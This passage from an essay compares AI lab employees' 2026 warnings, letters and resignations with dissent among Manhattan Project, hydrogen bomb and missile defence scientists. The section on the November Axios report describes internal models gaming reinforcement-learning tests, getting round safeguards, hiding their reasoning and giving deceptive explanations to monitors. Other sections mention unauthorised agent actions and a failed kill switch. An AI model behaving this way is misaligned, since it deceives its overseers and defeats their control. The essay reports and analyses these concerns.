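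Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed it. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to help build the means to do so. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

Dissent is an odd word for this, because the signatories asked nothing of their employers, and those at Anthropic agreed with its leadership. They had not persuaded the company to take that position, either. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, note that Anthropic had said in June that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work. Altman had also called for an international body to vet the most advanced models.

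The pattern of signatures also suggests that staff were more likely to sign where it was safer. By one count from the first evening, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, where signing was safest, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab. Another explanation is that Anthropic hires more people who worry about AI, and the two explanations are difficult to separate.

Everyone who signed endorsed the statement that their industry may lose control of what it is building, which makes them public critics of the technology, though not necessarily of their employers. By the time 1,171 people had signed, 76 had added personal comments, and some of these went further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Schulman asked the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government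 got involved. A count of AI's dissenters that includes all 1,300 signatories measures how many people at the labs accept a worry that their leaders share. The people who wrote comments like Gao's are a much smaller group, and a better one to compare with critics in other industries.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician little known outside the labs, said something much blunter. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge quantities of text, images and code, and had never worked on safety. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI, and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* quotes a former colleague who considered him a "normal researcher" with the typical concerns. A friend had once tried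 to persuade him to give up pretraining because it might endanger the world, but he had carried on.

Coxon had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary, but he stopped believing this at Anthropic. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Magazine article, the decisive moment was a conversation with the company's head of research about plans for the coming year. Some participants no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. Coxon also feared what the next models might be able to do. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and supervise the AI's work, but he thought that in another generation or so a model might have equally good ideas and work on its own. The Hugging Face attack added to his worries. He described his decision as mostly gradual and emotional,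 until "eventually it kind of snapped".

He announced his resignation on 8 September in a series of posts on X. The opening appears in Revkin (2026), *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He wrote that people at the labs "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit their fear in private.

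His other claim was about the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had grasped it and were racing anyway. He particularly objected to hoping to solve alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at high speed in the middle of a race. He argued that nobody should try this without extraordinary confidence that there was no better path, and that a private company should not be the one to decide. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work because "it's happening anyway". He also suggested that the companies might have to stop improving their models for a time.

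Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their stock vests, and he had stayed four. According to Mint, he said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is a decent answer to anyone who took his posts for marketing, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

### Who agreed with him, and about what

Former employees had issued similar warnings before, but current staff had not agreed in public so quickly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such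 systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Both men supported Coxon's account of what people at the labs believe, but they were more guarded about the companies' conduct. Hubinger said he thought Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's view that it was behaving irresponsibly, and he soon clarified that he considered the risk from present models low. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* reports that he worried instead about a future system that emerged from AI improving itself. Joe Benton went a little further and called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". He had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, and had been on the British mathematical olympiad team with Coxon as a teenager.

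Hubinger's and Marks's posts are still better evidence than another resignation would have been. A person who quits may have grievances, or may have misjudged former colleagues. Hubinger was describing his own team, and he still had to work with them. Colleagues were saying much the same in private. According to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", and thought it was a good thing.

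Within days Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all". Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help employees hold their companies to their safety commitments. She asked people considering leaving to also think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

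### How the companies responded

No leading company publicly said that Coxon was wrong. Anthropic said on 9 September that it tested its models for dangerous capabilities and would welcome a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk quickly agreed. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would slow or stop work on any system it could not properly safeguard. Google DeepMind declined to comment.

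The same week, OpenAI's nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He promptly warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and said the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The companies' actions were less clear than their words. Nolan reports that both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had recently begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Executives had reasons not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, some people at the labs feared that an agreement among rivals would break competition law, and Chinese companies were close behind.

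The sharpest criticism from within the industry came from Jensen Huang, head of the chip supplier Nvidia, who admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. The White House summoned the heads of the big AI companies, who promised in a document from the meeting to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. That was well short of the binding limits many of the worried employees wanted.

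### Was Coxon a whistleblower?

Both admirers and opponents called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejected the label, arguing that he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers tell each other in private.

Several journalists agreed that Coxon was not a whistleblower, and criticized him for it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had produced no emails or screenshots. He had not named a project that should be shut down, a manager who had ignored a warning, or a law he wanted passed. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected terrible policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon had disclosed no non-public information about either company's practices.

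Coxon conceded that he knew of no such case at Anthropic. He told Axios he was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, because people who have to race "have to cut corners".

The best reply to Coxon's critics, who were looking for misconduct, is that he objected to the labs' open attempt to build machines that might escape human control. He thought this would be wrong even if every employee followed every rule. If a company cheats on a safety test, an employee can leak the results, but no leaked email could have added much to Coxon's case, since the companies announce the goal themselves. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had the same problem.

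I think this reply works against his attack on the race as a whole, but less well against his statement that neither company was acting responsibly.

That statement is about how particular people behaved, and he could have supported it with specific examples. He had heard Anthropic's plans for the coming year but described them only in general terms, so readers had to take his word that people inside had acted irresponsibly.

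By the usual distinction, Coxon was a warner. Despite her complaints, Forlini thought his vagueness had one advantage, which was that other researchers might find it easier to speak if nobody expected them to bring proof. Steele and Kirsch both spoke that week without bringing documents.

### Testimony on camera, and a safety report writer quits

After Coxon's resignation, Palisade Research released *From Inside*, its series of video interviews with current and former lab staff, including Neel Nanda and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 at first. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab was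 paying her.

The series shows that such people exist but provides very little evidence of how common they are. Palisade acknowledges this limitation. It found its interviewees through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are overrepresented. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, also runs Palisade.

Irving told Reuters that the companies could simply stop on their own. He said they exaggerate the coordination problem that most of the executives and many of the July signatories describe, in which nobody can safely slow down until everybody does. If he is right, a lab does not need government help to slow down.

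David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI was more practical. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. On 3 October he announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had quit, and acknowledged that such essays had become "something of a cliché".

Robinson objected to *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards afterwards. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and airlines, which build in enough redundancy that a single human error or broken part does not cause a disaster. Fixing problems as they arise is reasonable when each failure is small and reversible, but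 Robinson thought that a loss of control would be neither. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" had failed to stop a rogue agent.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* sets out his two proposals, that AI companies should draw on the safety expertise of other fields and that nobody should build significantly more capable systems until scientists can show that such systems will make safe choices when no one is watching. He had considered staying to argue for this, but the company moved from one launch to the next so quickly that he saw almost no chance of changing it.

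OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Earlier detection would help, but it still finds problems only after they appear. Robinson had asked whether a company should rely on that method at all once one failure could be irreversible, and OpenAI did not really address this in its reply. Because he named a method, incidents and remedies, people with no inside knowledge of OpenAI can argue about whether he is right, which they could not easily do with Coxon's posts or Sharma's letter.

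### Leave or stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier, called on staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. Bengio is an academic, not a lab insider, but his advice addressed a question that divided insiders, whether to stay or leave. Nanda and Hubinger had stayed, and Mishkin had asked people to consider what they could achieve by staying.

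Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, suggests that objecting from inside a company and resigning from it depend on each other. Companies listen to objections partly because many of their managers want to do the right thing, and partly because they fear staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. On this view, companies take an employee's complaint seriously because the employee might leave, and each public resignation makes the next complaint more credible. But if everyone who worries about safety took Bengio's advice at once, the labs would lose the people most likely to object, and those who remained might have little reason to threaten to leave.

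On 5 October, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. The interviews suggest why so many had given up on persuasion. Their grievances differed. Some feared a loss of control, some objected to military work, and others thought they could do their research better elsewhere. Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, thought the argument between people worried about bias and people worried about extinction had left out everything in between, especially what happens to workers.

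Several had known about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone and agreeing with them, and then did nothing. He described the labs as running up a moral debt by building technology they say is dangerous to gain power now, while promising to use that power for good later. They can put off repayment as long as a competitor is still advancing.

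Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, including time on the Superalignment team, joined the 2025 court brief, and later left Anthropic as well. As 不懂经 summarises his account, OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and needed to believe that its competitors were worse. Both lines of reasoning led the company to build a more powerful model. Wu's account is valuable because hardly anyone else had criticised both labs after working at each for long; Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic.

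Some former employees still sought to influence the industry. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, founded an organisation called AVERI to promote independent audits of AI companies, so that the companies would no longer assess themselves.

### The anonymous sources of November

On 24 November Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises their concern that the labs' unreleased models may be too powerful ever to release safely, and that executives may be too intent on winning the race to care. Some of the sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted all training of new models to stop.

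They gave technical reasons. One was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to exploit the tests and get round its safeguards. Another was that models increasingly hid their reasoning. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that, according to the sources, the most advanced internal systems produced deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. A researcher told Axios that if companies kept making models smarter than people, the models would eventually "be able to trick us successfully".

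These allegations are more specific than Coxon's because they describe how existing, unreleased systems behave. They are also harder to attribute, since nobody outside Axios can tell how senior the sources were, or whether two dozen people spoke for thousands of colleagues or for a worried minority. The companies did not deny the general account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

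A tally of open letters and resignations would miss the Axios sources because they were anonymous. Even after September, when Hubinger and others had spoken openly and kept their jobs, some employees would describe what they had seen only in confidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees".

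## Atomic bomb and missile defence scientists

The atomic bomb is the exception people most often make when they say that no other technology has had as many of its builders warn against it as AI. Some of the scientists who built the bomb had doubts before it was used. Within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, thousands of scientists had joined a public campaign about the danger. Forty years later, thousands of American physicists refused to work on a proposed shield against nuclear missiles.

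The bomb's critics are awkward to count, because the same people could be publicly silent in July 1945 and testifying to Congress that October.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, with a British team in early 1944. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his article "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalls a dinner that March with General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked but stayed for another nine months. He asked to leave only when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project.

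Security officers then accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat could show that agents had invented some of the conversations in it. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

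Rotblat is often described as the only scientist who left Los Alamos on moral grounds. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) relays a more complicated account from Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown, who thinks the British partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves did not want foreign scientists taking what they knew to other countries after the war. A dispute over French scientists on the project had just given Chadwick a reason to remove anyone who wasn't British from his team. Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme.

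None of this makes his objection insincere. He spent most of his life working for disarmament and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But he did not publish the story until 1985, so anyone who counted the bomb's critics in the 1940s would have missed the dissenter who is now best known.

Rotblat also asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they told him they were curious whether the calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these scientists were a minority and that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

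Many of them also lacked information that might have changed their minds. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which former bomb scientists helped found, British atomic scientists learned as early as summer 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not accept this. David Hawkins, a former assistant to Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) that the scientists had no idea officials had discussed Germany as a first target in May 1943 and apparently rejected it.

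### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945, scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had built the first nuclear reactor, had finished their most urgent work and had more time to think about what would follow. On 11 June, a committee of seven chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck completed a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) described the committee members as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

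The Franck Report opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan mainly because it forecast a nuclear arms race. It argued that secrecy would fail, because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts and Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years. Nor could the United States control the world's uranium supply. Having more bombs than a rival would not make the country safe, since a rival that feared falling behind might strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few cities. The report saw an international agreement to prevent nuclear war as the only real protection. Such an agreement required trust, and other countries would find it hard to trust a nation that had built the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning.

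The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before United Nations representatives. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

Franck and his colleagues made a separate argument for readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. If an arms race was coming anyway, they argued, the United States should delay its start as long as possible to build a larger lead. Dropping the bomb would show every other government that it worked. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

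The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the forecast was good. The argument for delay was weaker than the committee could have known, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos had already told Moscow a great deal about the bomb. The arms race that followed also does not prove that a demonstration would have prevented it.

Four of the project's most senior scientists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, rejected the proposal within a week. They sat on a panel that advised the government on how to use the bomb. The Science Panel (1945) shared some of Franck's concern about the world after the war, and recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used. But the panel saw no demonstration likely to end the war, and felt obliged to save American lives. It concluded that there was "no acceptable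 alternative to direct military use".

Army censors later inked out a full sentence of the Franck Report. They also changed "million" to "thousand" where the committee had called the new weapon a million times more destructive than the rocket bomb.

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on Franck's committee, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and written the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 urging the United States to look into atomic weapons. In the spring of 1945 he took his objections to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes would not pass them to President Harry Truman, and Szilard then started a petition.

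The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, was a stronger plea against using the bomb. It had 59 signatures, but Szilard never submitted it. He sent copies to Los Alamos and to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. In the covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes. He thought scientists on the project would have much less excuse for silence.

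Szilard softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, carried 70 signatures including his own. The signatories conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They also warned that a nation that set the precedent might be responsible for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

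The 70 signatories included Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, and an assistant director of the laboratory, but 20 were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants. At least 12 worked in biology or health, which at this laboratory largely meant studying radiation's effects on living things. People whose job was to look for harm were well represented among the bomb's dissenters too, although many signatories were ordinary physicists and chemists.

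Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) reports that it gathered 67 more signatures at Oak Ridge, where the military stopped it on the grounds that its text revealed the existence of a usable bomb. The physicist Edward Teller brought a copy to Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying such political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed to have let Oppenheimer talk him out of it.

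Szilard gave the signed petition to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer under Groves. Nichols passed it to Groves, who kept it until August. When it reached the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. One surviving copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* is stamped as declassified in July 1957.

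Groves looked for a way to punish Szilard and asked Winston Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had given secrets to the British, but he found nothing he could use. The less famous signatories fared worse. According to the museum, few of them kept working in the weapons industry, because many could not get security clearance and others did not want to. Officials also drew up two lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition and the job titles, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. He is probably right, although the officials did not write the lists' purpose on them.

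### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Section chiefs showed staff five options, and each person put the number of the closest one in an envelope. The results appear in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945):

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
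| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People on almost any side can cite this poll for support. The first three options all allowed full use of the bomb eventually, and together they won 87% of the vote. Yet 85% of voters chose a different option from the first, which was the closest to what the government planned. The poll's meaning also depends on how voters understood "military demonstration in Japan". Some may have imagined an explosion over an empty bay, and others a single attack on a military base. Someone who wanted to bomb Hiroshima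 and then pause could also have voted for that option.

Nevertheless, the poll is a ballot of insiders taken before the event, which hardly any other case of dissent has. Only 19 of the 150 voters, about 13%, wanted to withhold the bomb from military use altogether. The petition and the poll suggest that most of the Chicago scientists would accept military use only after Japan had been given some warning or another chance.

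### How many people could have objected

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) draws on a once-secret personnel report. The project had 125,310 workers at its peak in 1944, but turnover was so high that it made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people worked on it up to August 1945. The great majority built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford in Washington State, which made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most.

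Estimates of the number of scientists are much looser. The National Park Service refers to "hundreds of scientists and engineers", while Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* has "thousands of scientists". Chicago has the best denominator. Daniels wrote that about two thirds of the academic staff he polled had voted, which implies roughly 225 people, and Gizmodo quotes a figure of about 250. The dissent rate for the final petition therefore depends enormously on whom one counts:

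70 ÷ 485,000 ≈ 0.014% of everyone who had worked on the project

70 ÷ 225 ≈ 31% of the academic staff at the Chicago laboratory

The second calculation gives a slightly inflated share, because the petition's signatories included a technician and a physicist from the Argonne site, which Daniels left out of the poll. It is still more informative than the first, and the share is about three times that of Anthropic's staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first evening. Most of the 485,000 could not have objected to the bomb because they did not know they were making one. Under Groves's policy of compartmentalisation, workers learned only what their own jobs required.

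Construction workers at Hanford left at an average rate of 20% a month. Those who resigned gave reasons such as illness, another job or the living conditions. They did not know about the atomic bomb, so they could not have resigned in protest against it.

Scientists who did know had few ways to object. Telling a newspaper could have meant prosecution under the Espionage Act. Even within the project, petitioners had trouble reaching colleagues at other sites, and Rotblat could not explain his resignation. The scientists could not count on Congress either, since very few of its members knew about the bomb. The project had no known public critics before August 1945, but their absence is very little evidence of what its scientists believed.

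The war affected the scientists' opinions as well as their freedom to express them. Stopping work in 1943 might have left Hitler with the only atomic bomb, and in 1945 many scientists had relatives or friends in the forces who might have to invade Japan. No survey could separate scientists who thought the bomb was safe to build from those who thought it was dangerous but that losing the war would be worse.

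### The scientists' movement

Public criticism started within weeks of the bombing. *Scientists Horrified*, a newspaper report from September 1945, describes 17 scientists in Chicago who had helped develop the bomb and were still doing atomic research. They said they were horrified by its use. Their spokesman, Samuel Allison, had hoped that a demonstration on an unoccupied island might have been enough. TIME's *Butterflies for Bombs?* quotes him as saying that everyone who worked on the bomb felt a moment of elation when it succeeded, but that the feeling "rapidly changed". At the same meeting, he threatened that scientists would give up atomic work and study the colours of butterfly wings if the army kept control of research.

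Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York had by then formed associations to discuss the bomb's political consequences. They became a lobby in response to the May-Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit, and would have set long prison sentences for security breaches. May's committee held a single day of hearings and called only supporters of the bill as witnesses.

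Many of the younger scientists thought the bill would make wartime secrecy permanent and ruin any chance of international control. By opposing it, they defied their own leaders as well as the army, because Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had endorsed it. They went to Washington, talked to reporters, and explained nuclear fission to any congressman who would listen. May reluctantly held a second day of hearings, at which Szilard and another Chicago physicist, Herbert Anderson, spoke against the bill.

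In November the site associations formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Within weeks they opened it to scientists from other fields and renamed it the Federation of American Scientists. It had about 3,000 members in 1946. Members of the Franck committee, above all Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of its report, also helped start the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Truman dropped his support for the May-Johnson bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival that gave control to a full-time civilian commission. Szilard testified to a Senate committee that winter. According to *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, a press report, he said compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by 18 months because it kept scientists from putting "2 and 2" together. This was a shrewd argument for senators who cared more about American strength than about free discussion. He also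 estimated that dispersing American industry and cities to survive an atomic war would take ten years and cost $20 billion a year, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years.

Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946. The scientists had helped to defeat the May-Johnson bill, but so had some of Truman's advisers, who disliked it for giving the president too little control over the commission. The new law kept secrecy very strict, and people who passed on atomic secrets in order to harm the United States could be sentenced to death.

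The federation's membership of 3,000 overstates the number of insiders who became critics, because many members had never worked on the bomb and paying a subscription is less of a commitment than signing a public warning. But if even a third had worked on it, the movement included about a thousand insiders, many times the number who signed Szilard's petition. Most of them wanted nuclear research to continue, with civilians controlling it at home and an international body controlling it abroad, because they thought an arms race between nations was the main danger.

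### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's hearing

After the Soviet test in 1949, Teller and others urged Truman to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body created in 1946, asked its group of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, for their opinion. All eight members who attended the group's meeting that October opposed an all-out effort.

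Some of their reasons were practical. The design then under study might not work, and making its fuel would use reactor capacity needed for ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected to the weapon itself because its power had no natural upper limit, so its only real use would be to destroy very large cities. Six of the eight wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing", but suggested asking the Soviet Union to join in renouncing it.

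Supporters of the weapon replied that the Soviet Union would build one whatever the Americans did. Truman agreed, and announced in January 1950 that work would go ahead. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that was likely to work, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the project. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion the next year.

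The advisers were very senior insiders who thought a technology too dangerous to build, but they were not public critics, because they gave their advice in secret and the government did not release it until the 1970s. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did speak publicly. In February 1950 he and 11 other physicists called on the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. When he criticised the weapon in *Scientific American* that spring, the commission had the publisher destroy about 3,000 printed copies and remove technical details. Bethe later went back to Los Alamos and worked on the bomb.

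Oppenheimer suffered much more for his confidential advice. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance. The letter of charges came from Nichols, the commission's general manager, who eight years earlier had been the officer who passed Szilard's petition to Groves. Most of the letter concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, and a lie he had told wartime security officers. Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and discouraging other scientists from working on it.

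A three-man board heard the case over four weeks in the spring of 1954. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and trusted more. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission upheld that decision four to one, a day before his consulting contract expired. He kept his job as head of a research institute in Princeton but lost his access to secret information, and with it his influence on nuclear policy. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision, saying the process had been flawed and unfair.

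Groves had encouraged this kind of investigation in November 1946, when he wrote to the commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had employed certain people despite doubts about their loyalty, and urged Lilienthal to consider getting rid of them. Wellerstein thinks Groves probably had Szilard in mind, but apparently not Oppenheimer. After 1954 other government scientists could see that even private advice might be used against them years later.

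### David Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Its planners hoped to use sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to shoot down Soviet missiles on their way to the United States.

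The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the US missile defence programme, would need computers to run the battle. In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of SDI invited David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing, which paid $1,000 a day. He attended one meeting, then resigned on 28 June and sent the office eight short essays explaining why.

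Parnas was an unlikely dissenter, since he had helped write the software for a Navy attack aircraft and still advised the Navy. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reports that Parnas had no objection "to weapons development in general".

He published the essays as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). They start with the difference between software and a bridge. Engineers describe a bridge with continuous functions, so a slightly heavier lorry bends it slightly more. If they check that every part stays within its normal range, the bridge should hold no surprises. Software moves between separate states, and a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result. The number of states also grows very quickly. A program that tracks just 300 yes-or-no facts can be in any of

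2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can test them all. Computer chips have many states too, but designers build them from repeated small parts that they can test one at a time. Software rarely has that kind of repetition.

Programmers cope by testing a system in realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong. Parnas noted that the Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter to fix software, and that soldiers in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls of their computer trucks. Programmers could not do this for SDI, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, perhaps 30 minutes long, with no time for repairs. The software would have to recognise missiles and decoys whose behaviour the enemy could change on the day, using a network that was itself under attack. It would also have to meet strict deadlines, and nobody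 could work out the heaviest load in advance.

He considered mathematical proofs of correctness, but these were too hard to produce at the time, even for small systems. He also did not expect automatic programming or artificial intelligence to solve the problem. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", though he did not claim that the software would certainly fail. If a government could not trust its missile defence, it and its enemies would both have to keep their missiles.

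James Offutt, the Navy officer who dealt with the panel, told Mohr that Parnas was probably right about existing methods. But he said the purpose of a research programme was to find new ones, and he was convinced that computer simulation would allow realistic testing. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody should do the research. It is a weaker argument for a system meant to defend a whole country, because a simulation can include only the enemy tricks its writers have thought of.

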